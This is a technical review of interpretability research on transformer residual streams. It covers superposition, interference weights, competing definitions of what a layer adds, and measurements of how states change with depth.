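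This noise builds up gradually, growing with the square root of the number of writes. Li and colleagues show that if a model writes each active feature once in a random direction, a width proportional to $K \log Q$ can be enough for all its readings to be correct. Here $K$ is the largest number of active features in the stream before any reading, and $Q$ is the number of readings. Computation can quickly make $K$ large. For example, a layer that computes which pairs of 100 active features occur together has 4,950 active outputs to write.

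Errors grow faster when a layer computes a wrong result from a noisy reading, because the next layer receives that result as input. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, warn that stacking such layers can make the error grow exponentially. Their networks compute logical functions of yes-or-no features, beginning with the AND of every pair. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and responds if at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both A and B gives an estimate of "A and B", since the other features in their subsets mostly differ.

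An error-correction layer after each computing layer keeps the error bounded. It assigns every feature a random set of neurons and a random sign for each neuron. The layer reads all the features, multiplies each reading by the feature's signs, adds the results to the feature's neurons, and rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. If the accumulated noise at a neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes it completely. The correction fails if the noise exceeds that limit, or if three or more active features push the same neuron beyond 2 in either direction.

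Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, networks of this kind can run circuits with about $d^{1.5}$ features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of layers can be any polynomial in the circuit's width. For $d = 4{,}096$, $d^{1.5}$ is about 262,000. But the proof for the correction layer assumes fewer than $d^{1/3}$ active features, which is 16 at this width. The results describe behaviour as networks become very large, so neither number is a prediction for a real model. Still, the 100 active features in the earlier example would be far above that limit.

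*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) reports a different construction that eliminates the accumulated error and so works at any depth. It also gives the first lower bounds on how large a network must be to compute in superposition.

*Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post about packing many small networks into a large one, underestimated how errors spread through several layers. The sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrects the calculation and traces the largest errors to small networks that should be inactive. Active networks leak a little signal into the inactive ones, and in the next layer this signal returns to the active networks as noise. The largest errors therefore appear only from the second layer on. Preventing them requires each inactive network to stay at zero despite small disturbances.

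The number of features a large network can store grows exponentially with its width $D$, but the number of small networks of width $c$ it can run in superposition grows only as $D^2/c^2$. If $z$ of the small networks are active at once and none may fail, that number must also be divided by $z^2$. For $D = 4{,}096$, $c = 16$ and $z = 10$, this gives about 655 small networks, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 256 if each had its own neurons. A model may therefore store far more features in the residual stream than its later layers can use in computation.

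Hänni and colleagues and *Circuits in Superposition 2* both assume networks without a residual stream, where each layer replaces the previous vector and can output a clean version of it. A transformer layer can only add to the residual stream, so to clean up a false reading of 0.16 on an inactive feature, it would have to write −0.16 along that feature's direction. This correction would be part of the layer's update, even though it carries no new information about the text.

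There is little evidence that real models correct errors in this way. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 small in which small changes to an activation barely altered the output, but they call it weak evidence.

They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable. If a probe finds "A and B" after a layer but not before it, the feature is new in the sense that the layer made it readable, but the layer may have produced it by accident, and later layers may never use it.

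### Interference weights in a one-layer transformer

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the 2022 toy model to study interference, treating $W^{\top}W$ as a table of virtual weights from each feature to each output. The task is to copy every feature to its own output, so the off-diagonal entries should all be zero, but with 100 features in 20 dimensions they are not. In a second model trained from a different random start, the useful weights were again clearly positive, but the unwanted ones were unrelated to those in the first model.

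Olah and colleagues call the unwanted weights interference weights. In a more complex toy task, useful and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones did not separate them. The note is informal, and they ask readers to have little confidence in its claims.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has a stream width of 256, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation or bias terms, so every path from one component to another through the stream is a fixed product of matrices.

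To make the MLP easier to interpret, they trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents to predict its output. They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and output logits, including those that pass through attention. This expanded 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The expanded model makes the same predictions as the original when the transcoder's error is added back.

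In one example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. This is probably because 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions at both the input and the output, so some unrelated pairs overlap. The model still favours "E" because the direct, attention and MLP paths all give it a fairly high score, while each path gives its highest score to a different wrong token.

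Turner and colleagues scored each weight for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities, averaged over text. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight, so harmful weights have negative scores. The "utions" weight is harmful but does little damage because other paths outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Across the model, a weight's size was a poor guide to its usefulness, but nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful.

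Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. But removing 70% still left about 99 million of the 331 million weights, 34 times the original model's parameter count. Cutting the expanded model to 1% of its weights, roughly the original's size, made its predictions much worse.

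In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, though many of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% for 99%. These figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may hurt the model more. In the sample, the total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. So interference makes this model's weights hard to read without reducing its accuracy much. Turner and colleagues suspect that no better score would make the model sparse, and that researchers need better components than tokens and transcoder latents.

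In another of their examples, a latent is active on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position information reaches the latent by two routes: it is inherited directly from the embedding and newly written by attention. The two contributions nearly cancel, so their sum is roughly constant across positions. Someone who examined only the inherited part would conclude that the latent depends on position, though the sum hardly does.

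The "utions" weight is strong evidence that interference occurs in trained transformers, because it connects two tokens and doesn't depend on a learned dictionary being right. However, a one-layer model can't show how much interference builds up with depth. Its MLP reads only the embedding and the output of one set of heads, and the model has no second layer to compute with the errors or correct them. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the largest errors begin in the second layer.

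Leaving out normalisation also makes the analysis simpler than it would be for most language models. Normalisation rescales the stream differently for each input, so a virtual weight that is harmless on one input could matter on another. Evidence from larger models is only suggestive so far. Earlier research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues note that the earlier researchers assumed these were interference weights without testing them.

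## Four definitions of what is new at a layer

In the line-break example, position information counted as inherited if it came from the embedding and as new if attention wrote it. That is one of at least four ways to define what is new at a layer, and they can give different results for the same pair of vectors.

Let $h$ be the residual stream at one position before a layer, $u$ the update that the layer adds, and $h' = h + u$ the stream afterwards. The same notation works for a single sub-layer, or for a block of several layers if $u$ is the sum of their updates.

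### Addition

The simplest definition treats $u$ as the new component and $h$ as the carried-forward component. It requires no assumptions and is exact for a single token, whether or not features are directions. The embedding and the new components of all the layers add up to the final state, which is not true of the other definitions.

The drawback is that $u$ includes deletions as well as additions, because a layer can delete something from the stream only by writing its negative, as Elhage and colleagues point out. For example, a layer with $u = -h/2$ writes a long vector, but $h'$ contains nothing that wasn't already in $h$.

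### Prediction

Another definition splits $h'$ into the part that a linear fit can predict from $h$ and the part it can't. The fit uses the matrix $A$ and constant $c$ that minimise the average of $\lVert h' - Ah - c \rVert^2$ over many tokens. The prediction $Ah + c$ is the carried-forward component and the remainder $r = h' - Ah - c$ is the new one. *ReSAE* uses this definition to choose what its dictionaries should learn.

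Substituting $h' = h + u$ shows how prediction relates to addition:

$$h' - Ah - c = u - (A - I)\,h - c .$$

Finding the best $A$ for predicting $h'$ is therefore the same problem as finding the best matrix $B = A - I$ for predicting $u$. The solution is

$$A = I + B, \qquad B = \mathrm{Cov}(u, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}, \qquad r = u - Bh - c .$$

In words, regressing $h'$ on $h$ gives the identity plus the regression of $u$ on $h$. The new component is the layer's update minus whatever part of it was linearly predictable. (If $h$ never varies along some direction, the inverse does not exist and $A$ is not unique, but the remainder is.)

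Suppose $\phi$ is a unit-length feature direction. A layer that strengthens the feature by 30% writes $0.3\,(\phi \cdot h)\,\phi$, and a layer that erases it writes $-(\phi \cdot h)\,\phi$. Both updates are linear in $h$, so the regression predicts them perfectly and they count as carried forward. For the erasure, $A = I - \phi\phi^{\top}$ and the remainder is zero.

Conditional erasure is only partly linear. One example is the neuron from the 2021 framework that subtracts $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h)\,w$. If $h$ is normally distributed with mean zero, a linear fit explains 73% of the variance in this neuron's output. The other 27% stays in the remainder and counts as new, even though the neuron only erases.

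The identity matrix in $A$ also makes explained variance easy to misread. Suppose $h$ has a total variance of 100, $u$ has a total variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The regression explains 100/104, or 96%, of the variance of $h'$, but none of the variance of $u$. High explained variance between two layers may therefore mean only that the updates are small compared with the stream.

*ReSAE* also uses ridge regression, which penalises large entries in $A$, so the identity holds only approximately. Along directions in which $h$ varies little, the penalty pulls $A$ towards zero instead of towards the identity matrix, which leaves some of $h$ in the remainder. Predicting $u$ and penalising $B$ would avoid this.

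The best argument for the definition is that every component first multiplies the stream by a matrix. So, leaving normalisation aside, any linear function of $h$ was already available to later components before this layer ran.

The restriction to linear predictors is essential, because an MLP's output is completely determined by $h$. A sufficiently powerful predictor would reproduce it exactly, and no MLP would ever write anything new. Standard information theory gives the same verdict: processing data can't increase the information it contains about anything else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, get round this by measuring information relative to a permitted family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$:

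$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) .$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family achieves on $Y$ when given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without $X$. In their example, an encrypted message in principle contains everything the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it, so decryption creates usable information. If the family consists of linear predictors with fixed Gaussian noise, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to h')$ equals the fraction of the variance explained multiplied by the total variance of $h'$. The remainder's variance is the part that such a predictor could not explain from $h$.

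What counts as new depends on the family of predictors, because a larger family can explain more. Even a linear predictor can explain part of a nonlinear computation. Suppose a layer computes "A and B" from two independent features, each active on a fraction $p$ of tokens. The best linear prediction explains $2p/(1+p)$ of the result's variance. At $p = 0.5$ that is two-thirds, so most of a new result would look carried forward. At $p = 0.01$ it is only 2%, so the definition works better for rare features.

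### Direction

The next definition splits the update itself into a part parallel to $h$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\alpha = \frac{u \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}, \qquad u_{\parallel} = \alpha h, \qquad u_{\perp} = u - \alpha h, \qquad h' = (1 + \alpha)\,h + u_{\perp} .$$

The part of a module's output perpendicular to the residual stream is new, and the parallel part only rescales what was already there. *Revisiting Residual Connections* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which studies image models, calls the perpendicular part the module's "novel" contribution. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026) applies the same split to language models.

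The best argument for this definition comes from normalisation. If an update is entirely parallel and $\alpha$ is greater than −1, then after RMSNorm the next sub-layer receives exactly what it would have received without the update. The split also needs no training data, because we can calculate it for a single token.

But when there is also a perpendicular part, the parallel part affects how far the state turns. If $h$ has length 10 and $u_{\perp}$ has length 5, the state turns by 27 degrees when $\alpha = 0$ and by 45 degrees when $\alpha = -0.5$. In editing experiments, He and colleagues found that removing the parallel part did less damage than removing the perpendicular part, but was still sometimes harmful.

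The amount of rescaling can also carry information. Suppose a layer doubles $h$ inside quotations and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, based on an earlier quotation mark that $h$ doesn't reflect. The update has no part perpendicular to $h$, so it contains nothing new by the direction definition. It does contain something new by the prediction definition, because $h$ alone doesn't determine whether the layer will double it.

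A more serious problem is that $h$ usually contains many features at once. Suppose $h$ is the sum of 100 perpendicular features, each with strength 1, and the layer doubles one of them. The update has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with $h$, and 99% of its squared length is perpendicular to $h$. Almost all of the update would count as new, even though the layer only strengthened an existing feature.

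This affects how researchers interpret the cosine similarity between $u$ and $h$. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, take a value near zero to mean a new feature, a negative value erasure and a positive value strengthening. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the same interpretation. In the example with 100 features, erasing one completely would give a cosine of just −0.1. Csordás and colleagues state their rule for perpendicular features and warn that superposition may weaken it. They add that when a layer erases or strengthens some features while writing others, the new ones do not show up in the cosine.

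The choice of reference vector also affects the cosine. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* describes comparing the update $u$ with the resulting state $h'$, which raises the cosine because $h'$ already includes $u$. For example, an update perpendicular to $h$ and a third as long has a cosine of 0 with $h$ but 0.32 with $h'$.

### Features

The last definition applies to individual features. Take a dictionary shared by all layers, and let $z_i^{\ell}$ be the activation of latent $i$ at this position after layer $\ell$. The latent is new at layer $\ell$ if

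$$z_i^{\ell} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad z_i^{m} = 0 \ \text{for every } m < \ell .$$

The dictionary-based definition comes closest to what most people mean when they ask what a layer contributed. A single update might strengthen "this text is in French", erase "the subject is plural" and introduce "Mary is the one receiving something". The other definitions return one vector containing a mixture of these changes, whereas a good dictionary would list them separately. It would also list "A and B" as new when a layer first computes it, even if A and B had each been active since the first layer.

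However, the answer depends on the quality of the dictionary. With TopK, for instance, a latent ranked just below the cut-off can become active because a stronger one has weakened, even if the layer wrote nothing along the newly active latent's direction.

Definitions also differ on when two layers have the "same" feature. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues required the feature to have the same direction in both. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) instead requires it to be active on the same inputs and lets its direction change with depth. A crosscoder latent has one activation for all layers but a separate decoder vector for each, so we have to judge where it appears from the lengths of those vectors, which don't change from token to token.

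Separate dictionaries can be compared by looking for matching directions. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compares a latent's direction after a layer with the closest match in each of three other dictionaries: one for the stream before the layer, one for the attention output and one for the MLP output. If only the earlier stream has a close match, the paper treats the feature as carried over. A match only in the attention or MLP output suggests a "newborn" feature, and matches in both the earlier stream and a sub-layer's output suggest that the sub-layer processed an existing feature. Some features have no close match. The thresholds for a close match differ from layer to layer. The labels describe dictionary entries, so they don't establish what happened on any particular token.

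### Information from another position

All four definitions, as stated so far, compare states at a single token position. Attention moves information between positions, so information can be new at one token even if the model has already represented it at another.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an example with the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The researchers took one latent of a layer 10 attention dictionary that was active at the last token and traced it back to the positions that activated it. The largest contribution, 0.52, came from "is", while "Dave" contributed 0.11. The stream at "is" already held a feature for Dave, which attention copied to "isn't".

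The addition definition counts the copied information as new at "isn't" because it is part of $u$. The prediction definition counts it as new to the extent that it could not be predicted from $h$ at "isn't", and the direction definition to the extent that it is perpendicular to $h$. With a shared dictionary, the Dave feature is new if it had never been active at that position before. The information can be new under all four definitions even if layer 10 computed nothing about Dave.

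Newness could instead be defined for the model as a whole. Under the feature definition, a latent would then be new at the first layer where it is active at any position up to the current one.

Under the prediction definition, this means also giving the predictor the earlier positions. A head's output is a linear function of $\sum_j a_{ij} x_j$, its weighted average of the normalised states. If the predictor receives this average for every head, a linear map can reproduce the attention output exactly, so only MLPs could add new information. This is too narrow a definition of new for some purposes, since choosing to attend to "is" may be the hardest part of the computation.

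### One token, two datasets

A two-dimensional example brings out the differences. Let

$$h = (x,\, 0), \qquad u = (-0.5x,\, y), \qquad h' = (0.5x,\, y) .$$

The layer halves the first coordinate and writes $y$ to the second, which was zero. Suppose $x$ is 1 or 3, equally often, and $y$ is 2 or 6, equally often. In one dataset $y$ is independent of $x$, and in the other $y = 2x$. A token with $x = 3$ and $y = 6$ can occur in both datasets, and in both it has the same vectors $h = (3, 0)$, $u = (-1.5, 6)$ and $h' = (1.5, 6)$.

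| Definition | New if $y$ is independent of $x$ | New if $y = 2x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | (−1.5, 6) | (−1.5, 6) |
| Prediction | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Direction | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Features, one per axis | second feature, strength 6 | second feature, strength 6 |

The regression predicts the first coordinate exactly. When $y$ is independent of $x$, its best prediction for the second coordinate is the average, 4, so the remainder is 6 − 4 = 2. Only addition includes the −1.5, which is the partial erasure.

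When $y = 2x$, regressing $u$ on $h$ gives slopes of −0.5 and 2 for the two coordinates. Adding the identity changes the first slope to 0.5. The fitted map therefore sends (3, 0) to (1.5, 6), which is exactly $h'$, so nothing is new by the regression definition, although something is still new by the other definitions.

The token and the layer's output on it are the same in both columns. Under the prediction definition, what counts as new depends on what usually happens on other tokens, so a different sample of text can change the answer. This definition is reasonable for avoiding describing the same information twice. It is less suitable for explaining a single output, because a later component may depend on the write to the second coordinate.

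The case $y = 2x$ may be common in practice. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP layers relay many features along a different axis without changing them nonlinearly. Unlike the dictionary in the table, their crosscoders could represent both $x$ and $y$ with one latent, since the two always occur together in a fixed ratio. The latent would have direction (1, 0) before the layer and a direction proportional to (0.5, 2) after it, so nothing would be new even under the feature definition.

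### Three features at 120 degrees

The features in that example were perpendicular. In superposition they overlap, and a new feature can look like the partial erasure of an old one. Place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other:

$$\phi_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad \phi_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \phi_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) .$$

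The dot product of any two feature directions is −1/2. If a layer writes feature 1 with strength $s$, the reading for feature 1 rises by $s$ and the readings for the other two each fall by $s/2$.

Suppose only feature 2 is active before the layer, so $h = \phi_2$ and the readings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The layer writes $u = \phi_1$, and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Feature 2 seems to have lost half its strength and feature 1 seems only half present, although the layer erased nothing and wrote feature 1 at full strength.

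The cosine similarity between $u$ and $h$ is −0.5, which would normally suggest erasure. The direction definition splits $u$ into $-0.5\,\phi_2$ and a perpendicular part of length 0.87. The perpendicular part is the new component, and it points 30 degrees away from $\phi_1$, the feature that the layer wrote. The addition definition gives $\phi_1$ exactly. The prediction definition also gives $\phi_1$, apart from the average, provided that the layer's writing of feature 1 is uncorrelated with $h$.

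A sparse dictionary could recover the right strengths, 1 for features 1 and 2 and 0 for feature 3, by searching for the smallest set of positive strengths that rebuilds $h'$. But the one-layer encoder of an ordinary SAE can't do this reliably, because it would have to give feature 1 the same reading whether the feature is active alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3. Its weights for feature 1 would then need a dot product of zero with both $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$. Since $\phi_1 = -(\phi_2 + \phi_3)$, their dot product with $\phi_1$ would also be zero, and the reading would be the same on every input.

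In a real model the overlaps would probably be much smaller, closer to the 1/64 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Writing one feature would then barely change another's reading, and the change would be as likely to look like strengthening as like erasure. But if a layer writes 50 such features, the typical change is about 0.11, enough to push a weakly active latent above or below its threshold.

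### Choosing a definition

The right definition depends on the question. Suppose a head in layer 7 first writes the feature "Mary is the one receiving something" at the token "gave", using information that $h$ at that token does not predict. Layer 9 then doubles the feature's strength, and layer 12 copies it to a second direction that strongly affects the logits.

Addition identifies which layers wrote the information. All three layers wrote something about Mary, and addition measures how much each contributed, which is what one needs to choose components for ablation. Prediction counts as new only what could not already have been predicted. By this definition, layer 7 adds the fact about Mary, while layers 9 and 12 add nothing because doubling and copying are linear. Prediction is therefore a natural choice for training dictionaries that do not repeat each other.

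The direction definition measures how much each update turned the state. All three updates turned it, because the Mary feature is only one of many in $h$, so even doubling it changes the overall direction. The feature definition identifies when a concept appeared, which here is layer 7. A dictionary that identifies features by their direction may also count the copy at layer 12 as a second new feature, whereas a crosscoder could treat it as part of the same one.

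## Measurements of how much the stream changes with depth

Many researchers have measured the length and direction of updates in unaltered trained models. They generally find that the stream vector grows longer with depth and that neighbouring states are very similar. However, both can be true even if every layer writes something entirely new.

### The stream gets longer

In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL and recorded the norm (length) of the residual stream at every layer. The norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, nearly fivefold in total.

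This is faster than if all layers wrote equally long, unrelated vectors, in which case the squared norm would grow in proportion to the number of layers. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives such linear growth in variance for standard transformers. Exponential growth requires later layers to write longer vectors, as they do in GPT2-XL. Normalisation gives every sub-layer an input of standard size, so the longer outputs don't simply reflect a longer stream. Heimersheim and Turner traced much of the increase to the weights. For example, MLPs in layers 30 to 43 produced longer and longer outputs even on random inputs.

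Their favoured explanation is that overshadowing an old feature is easier than cancelling it. To cancel a feature, a layer has to write its negative at the right strength, but the layer receives only the normalised stream, from which the feature's strength is hard to recover. If every layer writes slightly longer vectors than the layer before it, normalisation shrinks the older contributions automatically. After the fivefold growth in GPT2-XL, a vector written at layer 5 reaches a later component at about a fifth of its original strength.

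The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The growth shows that overshadowing happens, but not that the model learned longer writes because of it. The growth also has exceptions, since the norm falls with depth in parts of some EleutherAI models and follows an irregular curve at the first token of a prompt. The first token can't attend to any other, so its state is nearly the same every time. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that the model can therefore predict the scale there and cancel features accurately.

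Updates of very different sizes can produce the same norm growth. For the norm to grow by 4.5%, an update parallel to the stream must be 4.5% of the stream's length, while a perpendicular one must be 30%. If the sub-layer outputs in GPT2-XL had their measured lengths but were uncorrelated, the norm would have grown far less than Heimersheim and Turner observed. The updates must therefore lie partly along the existing state, and that part counts as rescaling under the direction definition.

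More recent measurements also show the stream's norm growing with depth, at rates that vary by model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the average norm in a 46-layer Gemma model rises from about 940 to 42,900, or roughly 9% per layer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that the norm grows across five sampled layers by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in a Pythia model and 8.8 in a Llama model. At each of those layers, the GPT-J and Pythia norms were 4.8 to 20.1 times the Llama norm. An update's norm therefore means little unless we compare it with the norm of the stream it is added to.

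### How large the updates are

Csordás and colleagues made this comparison for Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Relative to the stream, updates stayed about the same size through the first half of the model, then dropped sharply around the middle, especially those from attention. They grew again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions behaved similarly, but Qwen 3 fit the pattern less well. In Qwen 3 32B, all layers contributed, the early ones less than the late ones.

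The cosine similarity between update and stream changed at about the same depth in Llama 3.1 70B. It started near zero, was mostly positive for a stretch, and was then largely negative until around the middle, where it turned positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret this change of sign as a shift from erasing features to strengthening them, with the reservations about superposition described earlier.

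Other researchers describe deep layers as close to the identity, meaning that their output is almost the same as their input. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) compared the angles between states in seven models, using 10,000 text samples. The angles were smallest between deeper layers, but blocks that included the final layer had some of the largest.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, based on a theorem by Sun and colleagues. Normalisation divides the stream by its scale, so a small change to a stream of norm 100 alters a sub-layer's input a tenth as much as the same change to a stream of norm 10. As the stream grows, each sub-layer's output depends less on small changes in the stream, and the derivative of the whole layer approaches the identity matrix.

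The theorem assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, properties that training does not preserve. A derivative near the identity also doesn't mean that the layer writes little, because a layer that added the same vector with a large norm to every state would have the identity as its derivative.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured sixteen models, including the Qwen3.5 series. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of states vary across inputs. It runs from 0 to 1, subtracts the average state first, and ignores rotations and overall rescaling. They report update sizes for six of the models:

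| Model | Layers | Average update length relative to state | CKA of neighbouring states | CKA of neighbouring updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.856 | 0.648 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.972 | 0.846 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.964 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.985 | 0.787 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.988 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.973 | 0.601 |

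In the deeper models, updates are generally smaller relative to the state, but neighbouring states are not always more similar. OLMo-2-1B and Qwen3.5-27B have almost the same CKA between neighbouring states, although updates in OLMo-2-1B are nearly three times as long relative to the state.

### Linear fits between neighbouring layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map could predict the state after a layer from the state before it. Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices with one row per token, holding the states before and after the layer. They subtracted the average row from each matrix, scaled each to a total length of 1 to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and defined

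$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2 .$$

The score is the explained variance of an ordinary linear regression. It was close to 1, typically about 0.99, in all the decoder models tested, including members of the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families. By the prediction definition, about 99% of the variance after a typical layer is carried forward.

Razzhigaev and colleagues then subtracted the earlier state, so that the linear map had to predict only the update. The score fell substantially. They attribute the high original score partly to the small size of the updates.

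As shown earlier, the regression leaves the same remainder whether it predicts the new state $h'$ or the update $u$, but the score divides that remainder's variance by a different total. If $R^2$ is the explained variance in each case, then

$$1 - R^2_u = \left(1 - R^2_{h'}\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h')}{\mathrm{Var}(u)} .$$

Suppose the score for $h'$ is 0.99. If the update has 4% as much variance as the new state, a quarter of the update's variance is unexplained. At 2%, half is unexplained, and at 1%, all of it is. We can therefore learn little about the layer's own computation from a linearity of 0.99 unless we also know the size of the update. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), which applies the score to text and image tokens in multimodal models, also uses a version without the residual part.

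Razzhigaev and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models on four tasks each. The linearity of the updates rose in all 28 cases, by 0.004 to 0.382, so a linear map could predict the updates better after fine-tuning.

An average score can also hide unusual tokens. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the linear fit was far worse for a few tokens than for the rest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that rare features trigger strongly nonlinear processing on those tokens. If so, a layer could be almost linear on most text and still perform an essential nonlinear computation when one of those features occurs.

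### An update one fifth as long as the state

In the earlier example, the old state explained 96% of the variance of the new one, and the update had 4% as much variance as the old state. An update one fifth as long as the old state fits these figures if both average to zero and are uncorrelated, since $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If they are also perpendicular on every token, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or 0.98, and the norm grows by only 2%. Everything the layer wrote is still new by the addition, prediction and direction definitions.

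*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) treats high similarity as evidence that a layer adds little, and calls certain late layers "idle" because the cosine similarity between their neighbouring states exceeds 95%. But a layer could exceed that threshold while adding a vector perpendicular to the stream and almost a third as long.

Qwen3.5-27B is close to the one-fifth case, with updates averaging 0.18 of the state's length. If these updates were uncorrelated with the state and varied along the same directions, the expected CKA between neighbours would be about 0.97, close to the measured 0.973. For OLMo-2-1B, the same calculation gives 0.75, well below the measured 0.972, so its updates probably overlap much more with the existing state. The comparison is rough because the update sizes are averages over all layers.

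Small changes also accumulate. If every layer wrote a new perpendicular vector one fifth as long as the current state, the cosine similarity with the starting state would fall from 0.98 after one layer to 0.82 after ten and 0.56 after thirty. *Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma 3 1B, using 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Neighbouring states were very similar, but states became less similar and further apart as the number of layers between them grew.

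Gahtan and colleagues worked out how much similarity the additions alone produce. Suppose the stream starts at zero and all layers write updates that are uncorrelated with one another but vary in the same way across inputs. The covariance between the states after layers $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, then comes only from the first $i$ updates, which the two states share. Substituting this into the formula for CKA gives

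$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_i, h_j) = \frac{i}{j} .$$

Layers 31 and 32 would have a CKA of 0.97 even though layer 32 wrote nothing that resembled the earlier updates. Layers 16 and 32 would have a CKA of 0.5.

They combined the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, the effective depth. It is 1 if all states are alike and $L$ if the states after the $L$ layers are unrelated. For the uncorrelated updates above, it is $2L/(L+1)$, which is less than 2 however many layers the model has. An effective depth of 1.5 in a 32-layer model therefore doesn't mean that most of its layers do nothing.

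Fifteen of the sixteen models scored 21 to 44% below this reference value. Correlations between updates largely explained the gap, while differences in update size did not. The layers of these models therefore tend to write related information, which fits the high CKA between neighbouring updates in the table. Correlated updates can still matter, for instance if each makes a small correction to the same prediction.

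Untrained models also had very similar states across layers. OLMo-2-13B had an effective depth of 1.18 after training and about 1.14 with random weights. Training raised effective depth from about 1.1 to 1.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it from 1.5 to 1.1 in Qwen3.5-4B. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the architecture and is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small Mistral-style models with an extra penalty on the angle between neighbouring states. This made the states more similar but the layers less linear, and the 650-million-parameter model's average score on the SuperGLUE language benchmark rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suggest that the layers compensated for the smaller angles with more nonlinear processing.

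### Means, large dimensions and first tokens

The one-fifth example assumes that states average to zero, but in real models they often share a large mean. Suppose every state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a token-specific vector of length 1, perpendicular to it. If a layer replaces the token-specific vector with an unrelated one, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is

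$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.9,$$

although nothing specific to the token has survived. Subtracting the shared vector lowers the similarity to 0.

Csordás and colleagues attribute the near-1 cosine similarities between neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 70B to anisotropy, the tendency of states to point in similar directions. A simple check for this effect is to compare states from unrelated tokens. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, then the same value between two layers is no evidence that the second layer preserved anything about a particular token.

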